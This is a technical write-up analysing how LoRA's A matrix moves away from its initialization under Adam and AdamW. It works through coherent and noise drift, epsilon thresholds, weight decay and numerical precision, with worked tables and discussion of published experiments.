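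Write the gradient of the entry in row i and column j as cᵢxⱼ, where cᵢ may change over time but xⱼ does not. The fixed number xⱼ comes out of both averages: m̂ is xⱼ times the average of cᵢ, and √v̂ is the absolute value of xⱼ times the root-mean-square size of cᵢ. Let κ be the ratio of those two averages of cᵢ, and let δ be epsilon divided by that root-mean-square size. The normalised step is then

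κ × xⱼ/(|xⱼ| + δ)

If δ is negligible, this is κ times the sign of xⱼ. Every entry in the row moves by the same amount, with the same sign as the corresponding input entry. Adam discards the magnitudes of the input's entries but preserves much of the input's direction. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the cosine between the input and its sign pattern is about 0.80.

When this step acts on x, the n products all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the effect on the layer's output grows in proportion to n. The proof requires that a fixed fraction of the input's entries be of ordinary size, that epsilon not dominate, and that the values of cᵢ not cancel over time.

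A small change to A can produce a large change in how it responds to the inputs it was trained on. For example, suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and is trained on the same token twice with a learning rate of 0.0002. Each of the r numbers that A0 produces from this input is typically about 0.58 in size. A's first real update increases the size of each by 0.74 × 0.0002 × 4,096, or 0.61. This roughly doubles A's response to that input, although the matrix has moved by only 1.6%. An update of the same size with random signs would typically have changed each number by 0.0095.

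Real training mixes many different tokens, so Liao and Yu also tested the prediction on minibatches. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics examples at rank 8. They trained each model with two ways of scaling A0 and three seeds, for a total of 24 runs. B's learning rate was 200 times A's. At sampled steps, they multiplied A's normalised update by the layer's input and fitted how the product grew with width n. The theory predicts growth in proportion to n, an exponent of 1.

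The results did not generally match this. With the usual starting scale, the exponent at step 5 was 0.31 for the query projections in the attention layers and 1.64 for the down_proj matrix in the last block, which takes a much wider input. The exponents also changed during training. Liao and Yu conclude that the alignment is not a general property of minibatch training and restrict their formal results to the single-input case.

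Their fits of the cosine between update and input are easier to interpret because the cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. Perfect alignment at every width would give an exponent of 0, while unrelated random vectors would give −0.5. For the query projections, the exponent was −0.48 at step 5 and −0.40 at step 620, close to the value for unrelated vectors. For down_proj, it was 0.17 and then −0.05, close to the single-input prediction. The lemma may therefore describe some layers much better than others. But the exponent measures only how alignment changes with width, so alignment in the query projections could still be well above chance at every width tested. The fits also use only four models, which differ in more than width.

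Liao and Yu also split the adapter's output into the part that passes through A0 and the part that passes through A's displacement, a measurement that bears directly on the fixed-projection argument. In Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B, with the usual starting scale, the part through A0 was larger. That agrees with Hao and colleagues' account of LoRA, even though the runs used normalised steps. But the settings may explain much of this result. Their main Llama accuracy tests held A's learning rate at 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate in the example above, and their A0 was 1.73 times as large as PEFT's default. Both choices tend to increase A0's share of the output.

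### When A and B move at the same rate

Under Adam, individual entries of A and B move at roughly the same speed if both matrices have the same learning rate and their gradients are equally consistent in sign.

If an entry's gradient is a steady part μ plus random noise with standard deviation τ, its average normalised step is about μ/√(μ² + τ²). This average is about 0.1 when the noise is ten times the steady part. With no steady part, the steps are still typically about 0.23 in size, because m̂ averages over only about ten gradients, but they have no consistent direction. Two entries with equally large gradients can therefore drift at very different rates.

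A's gradients may well be less consistent than B's early in a run. B's gradient is sGAᵀ, and A is almost constant over the first few steps, so the signs of B's gradient depend mainly on G. A's gradient, sBᵀG, also depends on B, whose entries start at zero and can easily change sign while they are small. If G is noisy, B at first consists mostly of accumulated noise, and its product with the next noisy G has little consistent direction. A consistent direction should become clearer as B's steps add up. Liao and Yu assume in their theory that A's updates do not cancel over time, rather than deriving this from how A and B are trained.

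Even equal steps change A and B by very different amounts relative to their starting values. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, A and B have the same number of entries. At a learning rate of 0.0002 and rank 16, a normalised step of 1 in every entry moves each matrix by a distance of 0.051. A0 has a size of 2.31, so A changes by 2.2%, while B started at zero, so its entire value comes from the step. Early in a run, equal movement is therefore enough to produce the pattern Zhu and colleagues found, in which A follows the seed and B follows the task. Whether this pattern lasts depends on how the later steps add up.

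## How the steps add up over a schedule

Adam moves an entry of A by roughly the learning rate at each step, but successive steps can cancel. The entry's final distance from its starting value depends mainly on how often its steps share a sign, and also on how the learning rate changes during the run.

### Coherent drift and noise drift

Suppose every normalised step has size 1 and the learning rate is η. If an entry's steps all have the same sign, the entry moves by ηT over T steps. This is called coherent drift here. If the signs are random and independent, most of the movement cancels, and the result is noise drift. The squared displacement still grows by η² per step on average, so the typical displacement after T steps is η√T. Over 10,000 steps, coherent drift moves an entry 100 times as far as noise drift.

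Both formulas assume a constant learning rate, but most fine-tuning runs lower it during training. If it falls linearly from η to zero, its average is η/2, so coherent drift is ηT/2. Noise drift depends on the average squared rate, which is η²/3, so it becomes η√(T/3). Adding a linear warm-up before the decline doesn't change these results if T includes the warm-up steps, because a rising ramp has the same averages as a falling one. For the common cosine decline to zero, coherent drift is still ηT/2 and noise drift is η√(3T/8).

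### Why momentum leaves noise drift unchanged

Adam's averaging shrinks purely random steps to a typical size of about 0.23η. It also makes neighbouring steps similar, so they cancel less than independent steps would, and the noise drift over T steps is larger than 0.23η√T.

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) avoids this problem by adding up everything a single gradient contributes over the rest of the run. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient contributes 10% of its normalised value to the current step, 9% to the next, 8.1% to the one after that, and so on. These contributions total 100% for any β₁, so each gradient eventually moves the entry by about η. If the gradients are independent, T of them move it by about η√T.

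Adding up the steps gives the same answer. Neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9, steps two apart 0.81, and so on. These correlations multiply the variance of the sum by 1 + 2(0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 19, so they multiply its typical size by √19, or about 4.36, and 4.36 × 0.23 is about 1. The result needs small corrections at the start of a run, while Adam's averages are still filling up, and at the end, when the last few gradients have not yet had their full effect.

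Kosson and colleagues assume that noise dominates the gradients and that its distribution stays the same over time. They present this as a simplified model, but its predictions matched a variety of real networks well. Noise drift in A could be smaller than the model implies, because once A has drifted far enough to raise the loss, the gradient pushes it back. Also, when batches are drawn without repeats, the deviations of their gradients from the dataset's average sum to zero over a full pass, provided the weights barely change in that time. This cancellation is probably weak for A at first, because A's gradient is proportional to B, which is changing quickly.

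### How far A turns away from A0

Let D be the relative displacement. When every entry moves by a similar amount, D is that amount divided by the standard deviation of A0's entries. If the displacement is unrelated to A0, the cosine between A and A0 is

cos(A, A0) = 1/√(1 + D²)

For a layer with n = 4096 and PEFT's default initialization, the down-projection matrix's entries start with a standard deviation of 0.0090. The table gives the cosine for a learning rate of 0.0001 without weight decay. These are calculations with unit-size steps, not measurements.

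| Steps | Noise drift, constant rate | Noise drift, linear decline | Coherent drift, constant rate | Coherent drift, linear decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.27 | 0.44 | about 0 | about 0 |

After 1,000 steps, the same optimizer at the same learning rate could leave A almost parallel or almost perpendicular to A0, depending on the signs of the steps. In a short run with noisy gradients, Adam would produce a cosine of 0.94 or more between A and A0 even if the data contained no useful signal for training A.

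### The time A needs to leave its starting state

Thinking Machines express the same idea as the ratio of the standard deviation of A0's entries to A's learning rate. They reason that Adam changes each entry of A by about one learning rate per step, so the ratio determines how many steps it takes to "significantly transform A away from its initial state". At width 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the ratio is 90.

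Only the size of the displacement relative to A0 matters. Suppose someone doubles both A0 and A's learning rate and halves alpha. With Adam and an epsilon of zero, every later A is exactly twice what it would have been, and the model's outputs are the same at every step. The displacement doubles along with A0, so D does not change.

The displacement becomes as large as A0 after exactly the estimated number of steps if the drift is coherent, but this takes the square of that number if the drift comes from noise.

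| Learning rate | Steps for coherent drift to equal A0 | Steps for noise drift to equal A0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 902 | 814,000 |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 0.0002 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 81 |

These figures are for width 4,096 and a constant learning rate. If the rate instead declines linearly to zero, the coherent figures double and the noise figures triple. In a layer four times as wide, the entries of A0 are half as large, so the coherent figures halve and the noise figures fall to a quarter. A single adapter can therefore have some layers close to A0 and others far from it, even if Adam updated them all in the same way. Rank does not appear in the calculation, because PEFT's starting range depends only on the width.

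For a gradient with a steady part μ and noise of standard deviation τ, the average normalised step is c = μ/√(μ² + τ²), so the squared displacement of an entry is roughly

η² × (c²T² + (1 − c²)T)

The first term is coherent drift and the second is noise drift. They are equal at T = (τ/μ)². If the noise is ten times the steady part, coherent drift is larger than noise drift after 100 steps. At step 1,000, with a width of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the cosine with A0 is 0.65, compared with 0.94 for noise alone. If the noise is 100 times the steady part, the two terms are equal at 10,000 steps, and many LoRA runs are shorter than that.

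The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so with larger batches the crossover comes after fewer steps but about the same number of training examples.

*LoRA Training Dynamics*, a blog post by Tarushii Goel (2025), gives a reason to expect some coherent movement early in training. Under plain gradient descent with a constant gradient G, the parts of A that lie along G's strongest input directions grow fastest, as in power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's top singular vector. Goel trained a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.2-1B on Tulu-3, a set of instruction-following examples. The cosine between A's single row and the top right singular vector of G started small and rose sharply within a few steps. It never reached 1, which Goel attributes to noise and to changes in G during training.

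This is evidence that A can turn towards the data quickly, but the result is hard to generalise. Goel does not specify the optimizer or learning rate for the plot. With Adam at this model's width of 2,048, even if every update moved A in the same direction, the drift would take 128 steps to match A0 in size at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 13 steps at 0.001. The adapter is also rank 1, so A has only one row to turn.

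### Measurements of A's norm

In *Stable-LoRA*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) plotted the norms of A and B while fine-tuning a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. A's norm stayed steady and never fell below its starting value. B's norm grew quickly but stayed smaller than A's.

Their standard recipe for such a task is 1,000 AdamW steps with a batch size of 16 and rank-8 adapters on the query and value projections. The learning rate rises for 100 steps and then declines linearly. They searched peak rates from 0.00005 to 0.0008 but do not say which one the plot used. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, weight decay removes at most 0.4% of A0 over 1,000 steps, so it can be ignored here.

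A displacement unrelated to A's initial value multiplies A's norm by √(1 + D²). The drift formulas predict the following growth for this model's width of 896 and PEFT's default initialization.

| Peak learning rate | Final norm of A under noise drift | Final norm of A under coherent drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 1.00 × the start | 1.6 × the start |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 × the start | 2.8 × the start |
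| 0.0008 | 1.25 × the start | 21 × the start |

A steady norm therefore rules out full-size coherent drift across all of A's entries, even at the lowest learning rate tested. Noise drift would keep the norm steady at low and moderate rates, but a limited amount of coherent drift could also be present. If "steady" means growth of less than 5%, then D is at most 0.32. At a peak rate of 0.0001, this allows an average step c as large as 0.12. By the formula above, coherent drift would account for most of the displacement at that value.

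The calculation depends on the range of A0's starting entries, which is uncertain. Wu and colleagues write that they drew the entries from between −1/n and 1/n, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the usual start as having a variance of 1/n, which implies much larger entries. The Kaiming-uniform start that Hugging Face documents as PEFT's default has a limit of 1/√n. The 1/n limit is probably a misprint for 1/√n, because A's norm stayed steady. With a limit of 1/n, A0's entries would have a standard deviation of only 0.00064, and noise drift alone would raise A's norm by 73% at the lowest learning rate. With a variance of 1/n, coherent drift would still raise the norm by 25% at that rate, so the conclusion would stand.

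Equal updates to A and B would also produce this plot, although Wu and colleagues infer from A's steady norm that its updates are small and from B's rapid growth that B's are large. B starts at zero, so its norm equals the distance it has moved. A starts at A0, and a displacement orthogonal to A0 and a tenth its size raises A's norm by only 0.5%. Comparing how far the two matrices moved requires subtracting A0 from A first.

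### How much of the output passes through A0

Liao and Yu did subtract A0 when they split the adapter's output into a part through A0 and a part through A's displacement. For a layer input x, the split is exact:

BAx = BA0x + B(A − A0)x

They call the first part noise and the second part signal, but these names describe where each part comes from, not whether it is useful. B is trained in both parts, so the first part, which goes through A0, can also carry learned behaviour.

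They trained Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B with three seeds each, for three passes over 10,000 mathematics examples in batches of 16, or about 1,900 steps. They computed the average squared size of each part as a percentage of the average squared size of the whole output. The percentages include a cross term, which is negative when the two parts partly cancel.

| Model | Through A0 | Through A's displacement | Cross term |
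|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 117.2% | 4.9% | −22.1% |
| Llama 3-8B | 117.4% | 8.1% | −25.5% |

The part through A0 was dominant within the first 5% of a pass, or about 30 steps, and remained so throughout. After taking square roots, the part through the displacement was about 20% as large as the part through A0 in the smaller model and 26% in the larger one.

These shares are much larger than noise drift would explain. If the measurement used Liao and Yu's usual A0 and their default learning rate of 0.00001 for A, noise drift over 1,900 steps would make D at most 0.020 in the smaller model (width 2,048) and 0.028 in the larger (width 4,096). A displacement made of independent random entries would make up about the same share of the output as of the weights, but the measured shares are roughly ten times these values of D. So either A moved further than noise drift predicts, or its displacement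 pointed towards the layer's inputs, or both.

The cross term is further evidence of structure in A's updates. The percentages imply that the cosine between the two parts of the output is about −0.46 in the smaller model and −0.41 in the larger, so A's updates tended to cancel some of what B produced through A0. Random displacements would reinforce the part through A0 as often as they opposed it, and the cross term would average about zero. The cancellation is therefore hard to explain as random movement, though it does not show that A learned the task.

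A0's dominance also depends on the settings. If the updates kept the same directions at a learning rate of 0.0001, the part through the displacement would be two to three times as large as the part through A0. This is only a rough extrapolation, because the directions would not stay exactly the same.

In a second experiment, Liao and Yu shrank A0's entries by a further factor of √n, which is 64 at a width of 4,096. The part of the output that passes through A's displacement from A0 then accounted for 86% of the squared output in the smaller model and 90% in the larger, while the part that passes through A0 accounted for 3% and 1.5%. Which part dominates therefore depends heavily on how large A0 is relative to the learning rate.

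### Movement without learning, and learning without much movement

Noise drift can move A far from A0 without A learning anything, so displacement alone doesn't show how much A has learned. At a constant learning rate, after 100,000 steps of pure noise drift, A has a cosine of only 0.27 with A0 (last row of the table of cosines), and the standard deviation of its entries has grown from 0.009 to 0.033. If the noise is independent from entry to entry, A is still a random matrix. Its singular values are 3.6 times as large as A0's, but their relative spread is no greater.

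Learning can also have almost no effect on the cosine between A and A0. Suppose the noise in each gradient is 100 times as large as the steady part, and the steady part pushes every row of A towards one input pattern whose 4,096 entries are all 1 or −1. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, the steady part has moved each entry of A by 0.001. The cosine is 0.94, and to two decimal places it would be the same without the steady part. But when A is applied to that pattern, the small changes add up, and each of the r numbers it produces grows from a typical size of 0.58 to about 4.1. Noise drift alone would typically change each number by 0.2.

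In practice, gradient noise is unlikely to be independent across A's entries, because A's gradients are built from the layer's inputs. Random-sign steps could therefore accumulate most in the directions where the training inputs vary most. A would then contain some information about the inputs without having learned anything useful for the task, and its singular values would be more spread out than those of a random matrix with independent entries.

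A plot of trained weights can also make large movements look small. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025), which proposes a progressive way to train adapters, reports a texture-classification experiment with five seeds and four learning rates. The final weights formed tight clusters around their own starting points in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map designed to keep near neighbours together. The paper interprets this as "lazy training", in which weights stay near where they began.

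The plot shows that the seed strongly affects the final weights, as the earlier similarity studies also found, but it gives little information about how far A moves from A0. If noise drift moves A by 1.1 times the size of A0, its cosine with A0 falls to 0.67. A is still closer to A0 than to any other seed's starting point, which is about 1.8 times the size of A0 away, so a map of near neighbours would still group it with its own seed.

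### Long runs, high ranks and reinforcement learning

No published study appears to report how far A moves from A0 in runs of more than 10,000 steps, at ranks in the hundreds, or in reinforcement learning, although such runs are fairly common. For example, Liao and Yu's commonsense training makes one pass over 170,000 examples in batches of 16, or about 10,600 steps, but they report only accuracy for those runs.

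The closest evidence for high ranks and large datasets comes from Thinking Machines, who trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 at constant learning rates. At the end of full runs on Tulu-3 and OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning examples, B had a larger spectral norm (largest singular value) than A, which gives a rough idea of how far B had moved. In a square layer of width 4,096 at rank 16, A0's largest singular value is about 0.61. For B's to exceed that, B's entries must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.0024, about a quarter of that of A0's entries. They must be larger still unless all of B's columns point in the same direction. If A's entries moved as far as B's, A's relative displacement was at least 0.27.

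That lower bound assumes equal movement, which nobody tested in these runs. It also weakens as the rank rises, falling to about 0.06 at rank 512, because a matrix with more columns can have a large singular value with smaller entries. But the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, so the drift formulas predict similar relative displacements at high and low rank.

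In reinforcement learning, the balance between coherent and noise drift may be different. Liu and colleagues turned supervised fine-tuning into reinforcement learning one change at a time. They first replaced the worked solutions with the model's own correct answers, and the adapter's dynamics stayed similar. The dynamics changed when they subtracted the average reward of all answers to the same problem, which gave worse-than-average answers negative weights. At low learning rates, the column space of BA then turned faster, much as it did in full reinforcement learning.

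They attribute this to subtracting the average, which removes much of the gradient that a problem's answers share. That shared part would otherwise keep successive updates pointing in similar directions, so without it, noise has more influence on their direction. They derive this for plain gradient descent on a simplified model, so it is only suggestive for Adam. If it also holds for Adam, noise drift should make up a larger share of A's displacement in reinforcement learning.

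Reinforcement learning also tends to use lower learning rates, which makes noise drift very slow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that Thinking Machines use as a point of comparison, was trained for 10,400 steps. In a LoRA run of that length, with a constant learning rate of 0.00001 and a width of 4,096, the cosine between A and A0 would end at 0.99 under noise drift and 0.09 under fully coherent drift. At such low rates, a displacement of even half the size of A0 would therefore be strong evidence that A's steps had a consistent direction.

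## When Adam's epsilon holds A still

The drift formulas assume that Adam takes full-size steps however small the gradient is. This fails when the gradient is close to epsilon or smaller. For an entry whose gradient g stays the same from step to step, m̂ is g and √v̂ is |g|, so the normalised step is

g/(|g| + ε)

| Size of gradient | Share of a full step, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Share of a full step, ε = 10⁻¹² |
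|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 91% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% | 99% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.01% | 50% |

For a noisy gradient, the same shares apply with √v̂ in place of |g|.

When √v̂ is far below epsilon, the denominator is almost constant, and the update becomes η × m̂/ε. This is gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of η/ε, which is 20,000 for η = 0.0002 and ε = 10⁻⁸. A gradient ten times smaller moves the entry a tenth as far.

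Suppose every entry of A has a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ for 1,000 steps at this learning rate, in a layer of width 4,096. Adam moves each entry by 0.002, and the cosine between A and A0 ends at 0.98. With epsilon at zero, the same gradients would move each entry by 0.2, and the cosine would end at 0.05. An A that has barely changed could therefore have received a steady gradient throughout the run.

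### Why A can meet the threshold when B does not

A's gradient is sBᵀG, and B's is sGAᵀ. *SDS-LoRA* (2026) uses these gradients to show that, under plain gradient descent, the largest singular value of B limits the size of A's step, and the largest singular value of A limits the size of B's. B starts at zero, so the bound on A's step also starts at zero.

In a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, if the signs of G's entries are unrelated to those of A and B, the ratio of A's gradient to B's is the typical size of B's entries divided by that of A's. After one full step at a learning rate of 0.0002, B's entries are 0.0002 in size and A0's have a standard deviation of 0.0090, so A's gradient is about 45 times smaller than B's. The gap closes as B grows, which takes about 45 steps if B's entries each keep moving in the same direction and about 2,000 if they move randomly.

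Warm-up initially widens the gap between A's and B's gradients. If the learning rate starts at a hundredth of its peak, A's first gradient is about 4,500 times smaller than B's. But at that learning rate A's steps would be short even without epsilon, so epsilon suppresses little movement.

A's gradient is slightly larger than B's after a single step if the same token appears twice in a row. B's first step then matches the next gradient, so the 4,096 products in each entry of BᵀG add up instead of cancelling. Epsilon is therefore most likely to limit A's updates when gradients are noisy, which is also when the direction of A's gradient is least consistent.

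Whether any of this matters depends on the size of G. LoRA papers do not appear to report the size of individual entries of A's gradient. Kang and colleagues found that when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on mathematics data, LoRA's gradient norms were well below those of full fine-tuning early in the run. At that stage, however, a norm over the whole adapter mostly reflects B's gradient. For full-model training, *On the O(√d/K^{1/4}) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm* (2025) reports an average gradient-noise variance per weight of about 10⁻¹⁰ for GPT-2. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the usual epsilon.

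The next table assumes a typical size of 10⁻⁵ for G's entries, an alpha of 32, a learning rate of 0.0002, a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, and unrelated signs. B's columns give B's first step as a fraction of a full step. A's columns give the fraction of a full step that A would take if its gradient stayed the size it is just after B's first step.

| Epsilon | B at rank 16 | A at rank 16 | B at rank 512 | A at rank 512 |
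|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 96% | 97% | 44% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 92% | 19% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 1.4% | 3% | 0.003% |

The common epsilon of 10⁻⁸ has little effect at rank 16. At rank 512 it more than halves A's early steps and barely changes B's. But after 100 steps of noise drift, B's entries are ten times larger and A takes about 89% of a full step. This epsilon would hold A still for a whole run only if G were much smaller than in the GPT-2 measurement.

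Epsilon also matters less late in a run than one might expect. As the loss approaches zero, gradients shrink, but √v̂ still reflects the earlier, larger ones. With β₂ = 0.999, √v̂ would take thousands of steps to fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ even if every new gradient were zero. A slows down because m̂ falls faster than √v̂.

### Settings that shrink the gradients

The scaling factor s multiplies both gradients, so lowering it shrinks both toward epsilon by the same proportion. Rank matters only through s, which is alpha/r, so with alpha fixed, every gradient is 32 times smaller at rank 512 than at rank 16. Liao and Yu cite work by Kalajdzievski that replaces alpha/r with alpha/√r to counter this shrinkage. At rank 512, that would make the gradients about 23 times larger.

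Epsilon also breaks the exact equivalence between different choices of alpha, learning rates and starting scale. Thinking Machines note that rescaling epsilon along with the gradients preserves the equivalence, and they give a single factor for doing so. That factor is correct for B, but A can need a different one. For example, doubling A0 and A's learning rate while halving alpha halves A's gradient and leaves B's unchanged. The new run then matches the original exactly only if epsilon is halved for A alone.

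Averaging the loss over tokens, instead of summing it, divides both gradients by the number of tokens. For a batch of 16 answers with 500 tokens each, the averaged gradient is 8,000 times smaller than the summed one. With Adam, this has the same effect as making epsilon 8,000 times larger.

Gradient clipping usually limits the norm of all the gradients together. When the norm exceeds the limit, clipping multiplies every gradient by the same factor, so A's and B's gradients shrink in the same proportion. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used a strict limit of 0.1 to train rank-32 adapters with AdamW. For an adapter with 50 million weights, a norm of 0.1 still means a root-mean-square gradient of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The norm would have to fall to about 0.00007 before the typical gradient reached 10⁻⁸. Checking the logged gradient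 norm is therefore a quick way to tell whether epsilon could matter for the adapter as a whole, though A's gradients may be far below the average early in training.

The 16-bit format FP16 cannot represent positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so it rounds the smallest gradients to zero. Early in a run, these are mostly A's gradients rather than B's. Training software usually prevents this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large constant and dividing the gradients by it afterwards.

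BF16, another 16-bit format, can represent much smaller numbers but keeps only about two or three significant digits. If the software stores A itself in BF16, rounding can erase a small step even when the gradient is accurate. At width 4,096, rounding erases a full step of 0.00001 for about three-quarters of A0's entries. B still moves because its entries start at zero, where BF16 values are much more closely spaced. The result would look just like an A held back by epsilon. As Thinking Machines note, training often uses 32-bit storage, which avoids the problem.

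### Width and weak inputs

Without epsilon, the effect of A's update on a single repeated input grows in proportion to the width n. *LoRA+* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) assumes this growth and justifies it with a simplified Adam that uses only the gradient's sign and so has no epsilon.

Liao and Yu give a counterexample. Every input entry is 1, and each entry in a row of A has a gradient of zero at the first step and 1/n afterwards, where n is the layer's width. The gradients never have opposite signs, so nothing cancels over time. But the gradient shrinks as the layer gets wider and epsilon does not, so the product of update and input grows like n/(1 + εn), which levels off at 1/ε.

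This applies to very wide layers. At n = 4096 and ε = 10⁻⁸, epsilon shortens the step by only 0.004%. If the gradients were 100,000 times smaller, the levelling-off would occur at ordinary widths. Going from 1,024 inputs to 16,384 would then increase the product by a factor of 1.9 instead of 16.

Within a row, epsilon shrinks the steps of entries with small inputs the most. In the single-input formula, the step for entry j is proportional to xⱼ/(|xⱼ| + δ), where δ is epsilon relative to the signal from the output side. If δ is 1, an entry with an input of 10 takes 91% of a full step, one with an input of 1 takes 50%, and one with an input of 0.01 takes 1%. Without epsilon, all three would move equally far.

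A larger epsilon makes A move less, but more closely in the direction of the input. For a Gaussian input, the cosine between a row's movement and the input rises from about 0.80 without epsilon to 0.96 at δ = 1. It approaches 1 as epsilon dominates, because Adam then becomes gradient descent. At δ = 1, the row moves 43% as far as it would without epsilon, but its response to that input changes 52% as much. So a small movement under a large epsilon can align better with the training inputs than a larger movement under a small epsilon. In a real batch, each row's movement combines many inputs, so the improvement is probably less clear-cut.

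### Epsilon in training services

Some current services choose settings that make epsilon almost irrelevant. The documentation for Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for fine-tuning models with LoRA, lists epsilon as a setting but gives no default (*tinker.types.AdamParams*). North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Types.AdamParams*, the documentation for a third-party client, gives Tinker's default as 10⁻¹², with no weight decay and no clipping. Tinker also sums the loss over tokens, according to Thinking Machines' *cross entropy*. With both settings, A's gradients would have to be extraordinarily small before epsilon limited A's updates.

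Loops, a similar service from Baseten, also lets users set epsilon, and by default it clips the gradient norm at 1. Baseten's *loss functions* page says that losses are summed by default and can be averaged instead. Summing enlarges the gradient, often to a norm well above 1, and clipping then cancels much of the increase. Even so, a norm of 1 spread over 50 million weights gives a typical gradient of 0.00014 per weight, far above an epsilon of 10⁻⁸.

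Older code can use a much larger epsilon. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training an open language model, notes that some popular codebases used a default of 10⁻⁵. Lowering it to 10⁻⁸ allowed larger updates early in pretraining, and the loss improved faster. In the rank-16 example above, if a LoRA run inherited 10⁻⁵, A's first updates would be about 1% of a full step. After 1,000 steps of noise drift in B, they would still be only about 30%.

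### Experiments that vary epsilon

No published LoRA experiment appears to vary epsilon alone and measure A. Liao and Yu used an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ in all their language-model runs. The shares in the tables are therefore derived from Adam's formula, and the nearest tests come from other kinds of training.

In pretraining, small values of epsilon give nearly the same results. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found similar results for every value tested from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) found little difference between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶ at its best learning rate, but 10⁻⁴ raised the loss by 0.10 at width 256 and by 0.30 at width 1,024. The larger increase in the wider model is consistent with the idea that a fixed epsilon matters more as gradients shrink with width. But neither experiment has a matrix that starts at zero and keeps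 another's gradient small, as B does to A, so epsilon could affect LoRA at smaller values.

Epsilon may matter after pretraining too. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, often diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon made this rarer but also slowed learning. The paper suggests the divergence happens because a very small epsilon keeps Adam's updates nearly constant in size even when the gradient is close to zero, so the updates are mostly noise. If so, a larger epsilon would also reduce noise drift in A, but the paper reports only overall stability, not how individual matrices moved.

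The most direct check on the arithmetic is a preregistered experiment in Kyo's *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026). Kyo trained a small language model and tracked the weights for one rare token, which occurs four times in the training text. Kyo recorded the gradients from a run with ε = 10⁻⁸, calculated how far they would have moved the weights at a larger epsilon, and then trained the model again at that epsilon. In the main test, at 10⁻⁴, the weights moved 8.9 to 11.4 times as far as predicted. At 10⁻⁵, they moved a little over three times as far as predicted, which was within the factor-of-four tolerance Kyo had set in advance.

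The calculation was wrong because it held the gradients fixed, but changing epsilon affects training and therefore changes the gradients. If epsilon slows A, the loss may stay high and keep G large for longer, so A would move further than the tables imply. But if epsilon slows B, A's gradients stay small for longer, so A would move less. Training the same adapter from the same A0 at several epsilons and comparing A − A0 at equal loss would show which effect is stronger.

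## What weight decay does to A

Epsilon changes only the steps that Adam takes from the gradient. AdamW's weight decay separately multiplies A by (1 − ηλ), so it can shrink A even when A receives no gradient. At common settings it does this very slowly.

### The decay factor

If the gradient contributed nothing, each entry of A would end the run as its starting value times the product of all the multipliers:

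decay factor = (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

where η₁ to η_T are the learning rates at the T steps. Each ηλ is tiny, so the logarithm of each multiplier is almost exactly −ηλ, and the product is about exp(−λ × the sum of the learning rates). For a constant learning rate this is exp(−ηλT). A linear or cosine decline to zero halves the sum and therefore the exponent.

The table gives the fraction of A0 that survives at a peak learning rate of 0.0002.

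| Decay coefficient | Steps | Constant rate | Linear decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 14% | 37% |

With a constant learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ, weight decay takes about 0.69/(ηλ) steps to halve the contribution of the initial matrix A0. At a learning rate of 2e-4 and PyTorch's default AdamW coefficient of 0.01, that is about 347,000 steps, far longer than most LoRA runs.

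### Shrinking A without turning it

Weight decay by itself leaves the cosine between A and A0 at 1 but increases the relative displacement. With a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the displacement reaches 0.86 even if every gradient is zero. Anyone who measures only displacement could mistake this shrinkage for learning.

The two effects are easy to separate, because AdamW's rule can be unrolled exactly. Liao and Yu write the result as

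A = ΓA0 − R

where Γ is the decay factor and R is the sum of all of Adam's steps, each multiplied by its learning rate and by the decay that came after it. Γ depends only on the schedule and the decay coefficient, so anyone with the training configuration can calculate it. Subtracting ΓA0 from the trained A, instead of A0, leaves what the gradients contributed.

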